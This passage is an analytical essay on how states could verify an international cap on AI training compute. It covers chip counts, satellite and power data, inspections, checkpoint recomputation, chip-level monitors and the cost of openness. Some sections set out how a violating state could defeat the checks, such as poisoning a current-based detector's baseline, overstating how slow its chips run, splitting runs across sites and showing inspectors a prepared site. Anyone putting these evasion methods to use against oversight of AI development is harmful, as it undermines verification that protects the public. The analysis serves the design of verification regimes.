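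The United States also had secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, although some arms control experts disputed this. Foreign visitors who came across either project could easily have taken it for a violation. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The other members could not agree on a response and suspended the meeting for a year.

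## What a state could open about its data centers and training runs

Suppose two governments agree that neither will make a training run larger than 10²⁵ operations, and one of them keeps the agreement and wants to prove that it has. No such agreement exists, and the proposed limits vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that would prohibit runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

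A state's declaration of its data centers and training runs, like a declaration of uranium, has to be both correct and complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a violator could misdescribe a declared run, hide a run in a known data center or hide a whole data center. It would choose the option least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch a false description 90 percent of the time, a secret run at a known site 80 percent of the time and a secret site 20 percent of the time, the chance of detection (p) is 20 percent.

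The state could open the following things, roughly in order of how far they reach into its work:

| What the state opens | What this can establish | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| lists of chips and sites | how many chips it admits to having | possible now |
| its territory to satellites, its power records to outsiders | whether a large site is missing from the list | possible now |
| its sites to visits and cameras | that the listed chips are there and stay there | possible now |
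| its staff to interviews and whistleblower programs | whether anyone's knowledge contradicts the list | possible now, with uncertain results |
| its records of computing work | a detailed account to compare with other evidence | records exist, outside audits are mostly proposals |
| samples of a declared run for recomputation | that the run took place as described | research prototypes |
| its chips to devices that report their use | what the chips really did | some chip features exist, but none that a rival state could safely trust |

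### Counting chips and finding buildings

A state's list of its chips proves little until an observer can compare it with somebody else's figures. The few companies that make the chips have such figures. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. If their records show that a country received 500,000 chips and its government lists 480,000, the observer can ask about the other 20,000. If each ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, those 20,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

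The comparison works less well for a country such as China, which is building its own chip industry, because the government could falsify both the makers' records and its own list. It is also hard to apply to chips sold before anyone was tracking them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings for only 15 percent. They think further work would leave about a million chips unexplained. Those chips presumably belong to many owners, so a secret cluster of close to that size is unlikely, but a hundredth of them, running for a month, could reach the limit.

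Satellite images can reveal a large data center that is missing from the list, mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Its building might cover only 2,000 square meters, and its cooling towers would probably stand out, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have one. One experimental classifier recognized all the data centers above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-meter container.

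The state could also hand over its utilities' records and explain every large load that stays steady day and night. Data centers have this pattern, but so do paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, of which the American government has counted 137. The records would therefore give inspectors a list of places to visit, but would not show which of them are AI sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government works to conceal them. Even the smallest such site could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a month, so satellite images alone cannot support the state's claim. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a violator can also divide its chips among many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International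 Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places might together carry out a large training run. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings.

### Visits, cameras and people

Site visits need no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable today, although they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, compare a random selection with the list, and install cameras to record any attempt to move chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

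A full count confirms that 10,000 declared chips are where the state said they were, but it shows almost nothing about what they are being used for. Visits and cameras mainly make it harder to take chips from known data centers and build a secret one.

Employees may know what the chips are doing. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, about as many people as worked on South Africa's bombs when that program ended. Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centers. An employee who doesn't know of a violation could still recognize a false declaration. For example, an engineer who spent three months on a job would notice if the state declared that it took two weeks. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a computer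 that neither government can use to spy on the other.

Interviews would be much less useful with a government minder in the room, as in Iraq. Baker and colleagues propose that the state send all relevant employees to private meetings of equal length, in a building that the observer secures, so that the state cannot tell who talked. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes rewards for people anywhere in the world who report a secret data center or a false claim. The SEC, the American financial regulator, already pays for tips about fraud and awarded about $600 million in 2023.

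Baker and colleagues think governments could set up such programs quickly but do not know how well they would work. A violator could limit the secret to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI systems take over more programming and research. The programs will therefore probably become less effective over time unless other evidence makes up for it.

### Records and repeated computations

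Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already keep records of which customer used which chips and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report each customer's total to the American government or an accredited auditor twice a year, using this formula:

operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

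Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days if they ran at 40 percent of that peak. A customer could stay under a reporting limit by spreading its work over several companies, so the companies would have to share information. Belfield suggests that auditors continuously receive anonymized usage reports, which inspectors would compare with what they find on site.

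A state that controls a data center can falsify the records kept there. The records are useful mainly because they commit the state to a detailed account, which evidence from the electricity meters, staff and chips may contradict. Inspectors can test the account by recomputing parts of it.

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. An inspector can load one checkpoint, run the next few steps on the same data and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint. If the state could choose which segments to show, it would only have to compute those honestly. *SciCheck* (2026), a design for checking scientific work, prevents this by having the developer publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoints first. A random number generated afterward determines which segments to check.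 The developer can then delete the others instead of storing the whole history of the run.

Suppose a violator computed only 90 percent of a declared run, invented the rest, and used the freed computing time for something forbidden. It would escape 30 random checks only about 4 percent of the time. If it invented 1 percent, it would escape about 74 percent of the time but free only 1 percent of the computing time. A fairly small number of checks can therefore limit how much a false declaration hides, as long as inspectors can reliably recognize an invented segment.

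Inspectors may not be able to tell a real training record from a fake one. *SEDULity* (2025) reports that researchers found a way to generate valid-looking proof of training with far less computation than real training, and that others doubt whether a robust check is possible until deep learning is better understood. Baker and colleagues describe further tests that catch known tricks, but a government could invent new tricks. Honest reruns also differ slightly, because chips round numbers and the order of additions can vary, and the tolerance that inspectors allow for this gives a cheat some room. *OVIG* (2026) avoids part of the problem by having the developer work on a public task that fixes the order of the data in advance, but a government training a secret model is unlikely to publish its task.

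The inspectors would need the weights, the code and the data, which the state wants to protect. The usual proposal is a trusted cluster, a small data center where the inspectors supply and guard the machines and the state controls everything that leaves the building. Ideally, only a pass or fail result would come out, as with the information barriers used to inspect warheads. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted machines "a tall order". Like Baker and colleagues, they list building them as work still to do.

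Inspectors also have to check which weights each run started from. A state could split a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations into two declared runs of 10²⁵ and start the second from the finished weights of the first. Each run would pass recomputation, but training the finished model would have taken twice the limit. The agreement would have to count the operations from every run that led to a model, and inspectors would have to check that any model declared as new started from random weights.

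None of this would detect a run that the state never declared. Recomputation shows that the chips really did the declared work. Without it, a violator could declare fictitious work to cover the time spent on a forbidden run.

### Devices that report what chips are doing

An outside sensor could check a chip without the state's help. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe onto the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detector was fitted only to recordings of permitted work, which was idling and answering requests with a small language model, and was designed to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden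 among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large run would produce. The detector also relies on recordings of permitted work, which an operator can corrupt. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. A site that declares some permitted training would need a different check, because this one treats all training as forbidden.

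Other researchers would monitor data instead of electricity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that crosses a data center's link to the outside world. The state could not later deny what had gone in or out, including the weights of a finished model, unless somebody had carried them out on a disk. Inspectors could not tell from the fingerprints alone whether the work inside was permitted, so they would still have to compare the fingerprints with the declared work. Monitoring traffic between the chips would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues say it would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster.

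Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between chips. If a state says a site only answers users' requests, it could divide the site's chips into groups of 128, with fast links within each group and very slow ones between groups. Text answers are small enough to pass over the slow links. Large training runs need chips to exchange far more data, so the site would be badly suited to them. Inspectors would have to see the cables and keep monitoring them, but would not need to see the code.

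*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test that fills a chip's memory with random data and asks timed questions about it. If the chip has moved the data elsewhere to make room for other work, it answers too slowly. Passing shows that the data stayed in the chip's own memory during the test, but the test does not cover the hours between tests.

Chips could also sign records of their own use. Nvidia and other designers sell or have announced chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result so that outsiders can tell which program produced it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried such a feature in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. In principle, signed records of every job would show whether a forbidden run had taken place, provided the state could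 not delete records or switch the feature off.

Such hardware is hard to trust when the inspected state owns it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and a rival's security features of this kind. A government that distrusts the country where a chip was designed has another reason to doubt the chip's signature. Baker and colleagues expect that neither the current generation of AI chips nor the next will be secure enough against a determined state. Designers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture.

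Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a separate guarantee processor to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would work only when both agreed. To catch sabotage in the factory, an international body could take apart one device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, it would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. A month-long run of 10²⁵ operations would need 10,000 compromised devices, which would raise that chance above 99.99 percent. Someone who only wanted to steal a finished model might need to compromise one device, which this sampling would almost certainly miss.

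Designers have not yet built a version that rival governments would trust. Aarne and Petrie say that raising the overhead from 5 to 10 percent to accommodate two processors would not make the design unworkable, but those figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

### Accounting for chip time

A state cannot exhibit a training run that never happened, but it can account for the time in which it could have happened. Suppose a declared data center has 10,000 chips. In 30 days, they have 300,000 chip-days of working time between them. Here is an invented account of how the state used it:

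| Declared use | Chip-days | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| permitted training runs | 150,000 | recompute random segments |
| answering users' requests | 105,000 | recompute random requests |
| idle or under repair | 30,000 | power meters and cameras |
| unexplained | 15,000 | |

The state has accounted for 285,000 chip-days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the remaining 15,000 come to about 5 × 10²³ operations, compared with about 10²⁵ if every chip had trained for the whole month. If the checks are sound and the assumed speed is right, the state has proved that any hidden run at the site was no larger than about a twentieth of the limit, but it has not ruled out a smaller one.

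Checking answers to users' requests is easier than checking training in one respect. Baker and colleagues think an operator can make an answer exactly repeatable by using whole-number arithmetic and recording the random choices. They roughly estimate that storing the requests would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of answering them.

Unexplained remainders add up, because a violator can pause a run and resume it the next month, or spread it over several sites. With 5 × 10²³ operations unexplained each month, one site would reach the limit in about 19 months, and 19 such sites together would reach it in one. Inspectors must therefore total the remainders across the country and over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing. If the limit fell to 10²⁴ operations, one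 month's remainder at this site would be half the limit.

The assumed speed matters even more than the remainder. Inspectors can verify how many operations the declared work required, but not directly how long it took. Suppose each of the violator's chips actually performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which Baker and colleagues' figures for efficient training make plausible. The declared training and requests would then have taken 204,000 chip-days instead of 255,000. The 51,000 chip-days saved and the unexplained 15,000 would leave 66,000 for a hidden run, enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The violator could pass the limit in the fourth month with an account identical to the one above.

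An observer can guard against this by assuming that every state runs its chips as efficiently as anyone has managed. An honest state with slower software will then seem to have 66,000 chip-days that it cannot explain. This is a false alarm in the earlier model's sense, and it makes openness more costly for honest states. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such a state technical help, which a rival government might be reluctant to give. They would also compare each chip's power use with the pattern that the declared job should produce, since a faster method might look different. It is an open question whether a violator could run a job faster and still imitate the expected pattern.

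A violator can also cheat by misreporting which server did which job. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in a day, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The state declares that each server spent the day on the job it does badly, which yields 100 units of each. In fact it gives each server the job that suits it, finishes in half a day and uses the other half for undeclared work. Inspectors can prevent this by refusing to credit a state for such inefficient assignments. A state might also submit code full of useless steps that it never carried out, which Baker and colleagues find one of the harder tricks to detect.

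When the accounts do not balance, the observer can investigate before deciding whether to declare a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then recomputing more samples or interviewing more staff, and in an extreme case demanding that the site switch off its chips during the investigation.

Processing uranium leaves waste that inspectors can measure years later, but running chips does not. If nobody metered a data center last month, the only evidence left is old logs, electricity bills and people's memories. A state that expects to claim it made no forbidden training runs therefore needs to let the observer install meters before the period the claim covers, even if nobody suspects it yet.

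A state could account perfectly for every declared site and still have a secret one. A secret site with 10,000 chips could do about 20 times as much computing in a month as the unexplained chip time at the declared site in the example would allow. Records of chip time therefore support a state's claim that it is not cheating only when combined with a reliable count of the country's chips.

### What companies and governments had opened by late 2026

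The voluntary steps of 2026 were much more modest, and companies took most of them. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

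A company that was hiding something could have made the same pledge just as easily. The pledge would burden a dishonest company more than an honest one only once the evaluators started work, and only if they could see enough. If they can read the training logs and talk to staff privately, a company with a secret training run risks exposure every day. If they see only the models that the company gives them, a dishonest company gives up no more than an honest one.

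On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that planned to cheat could have signed it as easily as any other. An auditor could make cheating riskier, but would need evidence that the company did not produce itself. Financial auditors can check a company's books against its bank's records. The nearest equivalent for chip time would be a meter that the company does not control.

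So far, governments have offered each other only talks. On September 25, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A government that intended to break a future limit could join just as easily, so taking part is not evidence that a state will comply. The talks could still help the two sides work out what each would have to open.

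Brundage recommends testing verification in pilot projects, beginning with companies and perhaps extending to military systems later. His model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two governments could similarly each let the other meter one data center for a few months. A violator could offer a clean site, so the pilot would not prove compliance. But the host could hide training runs as a test and count how many the visitors found, so both governments could measure p, the probability of detecting a hidden run.

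## What that openness would cost and reveal, and whether a cheat could copy it

A government that lets a rival meter one of its data centers reveals whether it has kept the limit, but also how busy the site is, at what hours, and perhaps whom it works for. The earlier model combines all such losses into one number, the secrecy cost c. For AI it helps to separate them, because the government would decide whether to open up, while companies would bear much of the loss.

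| What opening up costs | Who mainly bears it | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| inspectors, monitoring devices, slower computing | companies, unless the government pays | checks that run all year |
| exposed training methods | the company, and a state that relies on its lead | inspectors who need code and data |
| theft of model weights | the company and the state | a model far better than the rival's |
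| sight of military or intelligence work | the state | secret and civilian work on the same machines |
| knowledge of how fast the state can mobilize chips | the state | a crisis |

Published figures are scarce, and they mostly concern the first row.

### Inspectors, devices and slower chips

Site visits take little equipment but a lot of labor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scheme by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception, which is roughly what an observer would want when checking a hostile government. Brundage and colleagues do not think anyone can provide that level yet.

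Remote video inspections save some travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates them as fairly well established, and as invasive only during setup. Walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera are invasive every time. They make the auditor harder to fool, but also reveal more that the auditor has no need to see.

The best available figure for the cost of devices attached to chips is Aarne and Petrie's illustrative overhead of 5 to 10 percent, or $50 million to $100 million for $1 billion worth of chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a state relying on security features inside the chips might have to replace insecure chips, which would cost far more, whereas external sensors could be added to the chips it already has. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) also proposes a system intended to be quick to add to existing data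 centers. It would use repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so neither side would need to trust the other's chips.

Checking could also slow the chips down, though perhaps not when they are only answering users' requests. A cheat can exploit the small differences between honest reruns, and can even hide messages in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces these differences to a few causes. Most of them, such as the type of chip and the software version, stay fixed while the model runs, but the number of requests that a chip handles together changes from moment to moment. If the operator records that number too, an inspector can reproduce the answer exactly, and the check becomes pass or fail.

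Mathematical proofs might eventually replace some inspectors, but they take a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every step of a training run without showing the data or the weights. Another kind proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. It takes less computation, and the amount does not grow with the length of the run. But the score does not show how many operations the training took, so this proof cannot show that a run stayed below 10²⁵.

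### What a rival could learn

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, without special tools, an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing. Some checks may therefore need access to the data and code, which are among the things a company most wants to protect. Daley thinks even summary reports could give away a laboratory's methods, because a long series of them may reveal the rhythm of its experiments. A rival could combine the reports with power consumption, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when the next model is due.

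Theft of the weights is less likely but would do more harm. Suppose a state would lose 40 units if its best model were stolen, and inspection devices create a 5 percent chance of that theft. This risk alone adds 2 to c, as much as the whole secrecy cost in the easier of the earlier examples. The inspectorate might also attract thieves unconnected to the agreement. Faegre Drinker (2026), an American law firm, reports a similar concern that an American platform for reporting vulnerabilities could become a target because it holds so many disclosures.

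When companies share machines with the armed forces or intelligence agencies, a monitor who only wants to know the size of a training run might also discover which sites do national security work, how quickly the state can bring more chips into use, and where the bottlenecks are. Daley adds that patterns of outages could reveal how reliable the whole country's computing is. In 1932 the British Admiralty similarly worried that openness would reveal its low stocks.

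The list of chips is the least intrusive thing a state could disclose, but it reveals the most about mobilization. A joint secretariat could keep the list to itself and tell governments only whether it matches the chipmakers' figures, though its staff would probably include people from the rival country.

Monitoring devices might also let a rival interfere with the chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the processors that license the other's chips to run, it could build in a flaw and later use it to restrict those chips. People have had similar suspicions about the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, speculating that it deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The blocs could design the device together and make every participant justify each choice. Alternatively, each bloc could build the tamper-proof case around the other's chips, so that both want a case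 that is hard to open. Aarne and Petrie do not think this swap would work for the processor inside.

Baker and colleagues add that careless verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. An employee or a small company might have more to fear from its own government's new monitoring tools than from foreign inspectors. The model's c includes these losses only if the government cares about them.

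### Daley's loop

Daley argues that secrecy and doubt can reinforce each other. As the monitoring state's software gets better at spotting a forbidden run, it also gets better at inferring other things from the same data. The inspected state restricts what it hands over because of what a rival might learn from stored records with the tools of ten years from now. This leaves the monitoring state with more doubt, which the agreement's domestic political and bureaucratic opponents use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying, and the cycle repeats.

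A slightly stricter standard of proof can require much more access. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent suspicion that a state is cheating, and inspections find nothing. To lower that suspicion to 5 percent, inspectors must be able to catch 79 percent of violators. If opponents insist on 1 percent, inspectors must be able to catch 96 percent, which may require reading the code.

The political part of Daley's argument draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. His example is muffling a bomb test in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on the geology, the digging and whatever other traces the test left. Neither side's standard of proof in the test ban debate followed from the science alone. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason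 to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and what would happen to a cheat who got caught.

Daley does not measure how often the loop occurs, and the test ban talks only partly support him. Domestic politics blocked a final compromise on the number of inspections, but better seismic data had already helped Washington lower the number it demanded. So better instruments do not always lead to demands for more access.

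Daley only hopes to slow the loop. He recommends testing possible evasion methods against threat models that both sides have agreed on, with disclosed funding and independent replication, so that opponents can't raise the same scare every time an agreement is close. As a precedent he cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the comprehensive test ban, though he says there isn't that much time for AI.

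### Answers that say only yes or no

Daley's other main remedy is filterability, his term for monitoring that separates the fact of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which tries to give an inspector an answer and as little else as possible. That work demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley cautions that it does not show that a whole inspection regime could keep secrets from a hostile government. One reason is that records that are harmless on their own, such as those of repairs and power use, may together reveal the date of a training run.

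*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system that limits such leaks. An AI auditor runs in a sealed part of a computer, reads the company's code or data, and answers the inspector's questions only with true or false. In a test where researchers gave it the wrong code, it correctly distinguished compliant material from non-compliant. A cap on the number of questions keeps a malicious inspector from extracting more than about 80 bits of information per session, with each answer giving one bit.

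This budget protects large secrets very well. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, would take about 100 billion sessions to steal. The budget protects small secrets poorly. An inspector who asks whether a country has more than 500,000 chips, then whether it has more than 250,000, and so on, can work out any number up to a million with 20 answers. So the budget would protect the weights but not the state's capacity to mobilize. To limit such leaks, the two sides could fix the questions in advance and have the auditor answer them on the same day each month, whether or not anything has happened.

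The sealed computer also has to withstand attacks by its owner, which in this case would be a government. In one version of the system, the auditor sends some of the data to the company that runs the AI model, so the inspected side has to trust that company as well.

Some questions may be impossible to answer without revealing more than yes or no. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that depend on an outside judgment or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. In one example, a company wants to prove it has a drug molecule that passes every test, without revealing the molecule. The paper's proof uses a simplified version, a huge table with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test, where a zero means a pass. The company claims to know a row that is all zeros.

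A cheating company could pick any row and behave as if it were all zeros. Exposing the lie requires looking up that row in the real table, and anyone who does so learns which row it is. An inspector who can catch cheats will therefore learn an honest company's secret. Chiesa and colleagues prove this for a table filled at random, so some real checks may still be possible. They also show that the problem disappears if whoever makes the judgment signs each answer, because the company can then prove that it holds the right signatures without revealing its secret. But the signer sees every question and has to be honest, and two rival governments may not find a signer they both trust.

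Checking a limit on operations is a matter of arithmetic, so this obstacle does not arise there. It could arise for a rule that a model must not help people build weapons of mass destruction, if experts have to judge the model's answers. Testing models is difficult in any case. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from an American research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, notes that capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that a state might submit a weaker model for testing. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods and would be commercially useful. Such proof would help detect a substituted model, but only for models the state admits to having.

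### Keeping military work elsewhere

A state could reduce the risk to military secrets by building its AI data centers apart from military sites and running no secret work on them. Similar isolation is probably one reason governments tolerate inspectors in enrichment plants. Separation would cost the armed forces more, because they could not borrow chips from a shared site in a crisis. If they need 1,000 chips in a normal month and 4,000 in a crisis, they would have to own the extra 3,000 and leave them idle in normal months.

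The separate military site then becomes a good place to hide a training run. If it has 10,000 chips and inspectors may not enter, opening every other site proves very little. The two governments could instead agree on a maximum size for the closed site. With 500 chips, it could perform at most about 5 × 10²³ operations a month, a twentieth of the limit, and inspectors could add this to the chip time they cannot explain. They would still need to confirm that the site has 500 chips and not 5,000. Checking its electricity supply could help, since ten times as many chips draw far more power.

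### How wide the range would be

Openness separates compliant states from violators when the penalty for refusing it, R, satisfies c ≤ R ≤ c + pL. Here c is what a state loses by being open, p is the chance of catching a violator, and L is what a violator loses if caught. Nobody has measured these quantities for a data center, so the figures below are illustrative. They use L = 10 unless the table gives another value.

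| Situation | c | p | Penalties that separate the types |
|---|---|---|---|
| isolated data centers, good knowledge of where chips are | 2 | 50% | 2 to 7 |
| the same, but discovery comes after the violator has copied the model (L = 4) | 2 | 50% | 2 to 4 |
| machines shared with secret work, limited access | 6 | 10% | 6 to 7 |
| the same, with a 5% chance of accusing a compliant state | 6 | 10% | 6.5 to 7 |
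| the same without false accusations, but the violator has moved its own secrets elsewhere | 6 (violator 2) | 10% | none |

The second row shows why timing matters for AI. If 6 of the 10 units a caught violator loses are the forbidden program, a violator discovered too late loses only the 4 units of punishment. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences that both sides agree on beforehand.

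In the last row, a violator shows inspectors a data center prepared for them. The compliant state does its best work at the sites it opens, so it loses 6 by opening them. The violator has moved its best work to a secret site, so it loses only 2, plus an average of 1 from the risk of getting caught. Any penalty large enough to make the compliant state open up will make the violator open up too. A penalty could separate them only if p were at least 40 percent. Observers should therefore be suspicious of a tour from which the host seems to lose very little, although a compliant state with good covers on its equipment would look the same.

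Undeclared sites lower p more than anything else, and inspecting declared sites more thoroughly does not raise it. Suppose a light inspection costs the host 2 units and would catch half of violations at declared sites, while a thorough one costs 5 and would catch 90 percent. Observers have a 20 percent chance of finding a secret site. The violator uses the secret site, so p, the chance of catching it, is 20 percent with either inspection. The thorough inspection costs compliant states 3 more units, and the range moves from 2–4 to 5–7. If better tracking of chips raised the chance of finding secret sites to 50 percent, the range with the light inspection would widen to 2–7.

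Splitting a run among many sites helps a violator only if small sites are much harder to find. If observers would find one large site 60 percent of the time and each of ten smaller ones 10 percent of the time, their chance of finding at least one of the ten is 65 percent, so splitting makes detection more likely. If the chance per small site is only 2 percent, the total drops to 18 percent. What they find may also be only a tenth of a run, which on its own is within the limit. Daley adds that a violator can divide a run among companies or countries, so an agreement between two governments would need help from others that host chips and cloud services.

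Efficiency gains cause a different problem, because p can stay high while the check no longer rules out a dangerous model. Suppose the number of operations needed to train such a model halves every year. After three years, a run that used to take 10²⁵ operations takes 1.25 × 10²⁴. The hypothetical data center whose unexplained chip time would have reached the old figure in 19 months could now produce the same model in under three. A state could also train the model openly, within the limit, and pass every inspection. Reasoning models can become more capable without any new training run, by computing longer over each answer.

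*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that violations of a ban on research would be even less likely to be detected, because AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves few other physical signs. The paper suggests reading the scientific literature, as the IAEA already does for nuclear work, because some researchers might keep publishing.

### The case that large runs are hard to hide

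Daley still defends monitoring computation for now, because a very large run needs chips, power and many people working together, and may leave evidence before the model is finished. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about protecting secrets and argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing what governments or companies want to keep private.

Who is right depends partly on the limit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible would need this long:

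| Limit on a run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

Suppose a secret site has a 10 percent chance of exposure each month, from satellites, defectors or electricity bills. The chance of catching a run there before it finishes is about 1 percent if it takes three days and about 63 percent if it takes nine and a half months. The optimists therefore have a strong case if the limit is high, because breaking it takes a long run, but violators of a low limit could finish before anyone noticed. A high limit also permits more, though, and efficiency gains will make it more permissive every year.

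Baker and colleagues rely on combining six largely independent layers of checks, three that use chips or external devices and three that use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. If each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it 88 percent of the time. At a secret site without devices, the three that rely on people would catch it 66 percent of the time. The layers may be less independent than this calculation assumes, since a small, loyal team could defeat all three human ones at once. Baker and colleagues also expect violators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

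### Who would penalize refusal?

R is close to zero for the leading powers today, whatever p is. No agreement limits their training runs, so neither is obliged to open up. When a journalist asked the American vice president, J. D. Vance, about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes his answer as a reason to develop verification. The answer also suggests that Washington was not about to punish Beijing for refusing inspections under a limit that Washington had not accepted either.

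The most likely penalty for a government that closes its data centers to a rival is that the rival will do the same, and both will lose early warning of a large run. Daley thinks a bargain to stay open is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last and both fear a panicked race after a surprise.

R. Baker and colleagues note that the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to over a dozen countries. If proof of where the chips are and what they do were a condition of sale, a buyer that refused would lose its supply. A country already barred from buying them would lose nothing more by refusing, which resembles Iraq's position when sanctions continued whether it confessed or not. Washington could offer such a country access to chips if it accepted checks on their location and use. Rewards for openness are usually expensive for the observer, but this one could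 bring revenue to American chipmakers.

American companies currently face few consequences for refusing the government access to their models, because that access is voluntary. According to Faegre Drinker, a bill by Senator Mark Warner would replace voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review, backed by penalties.

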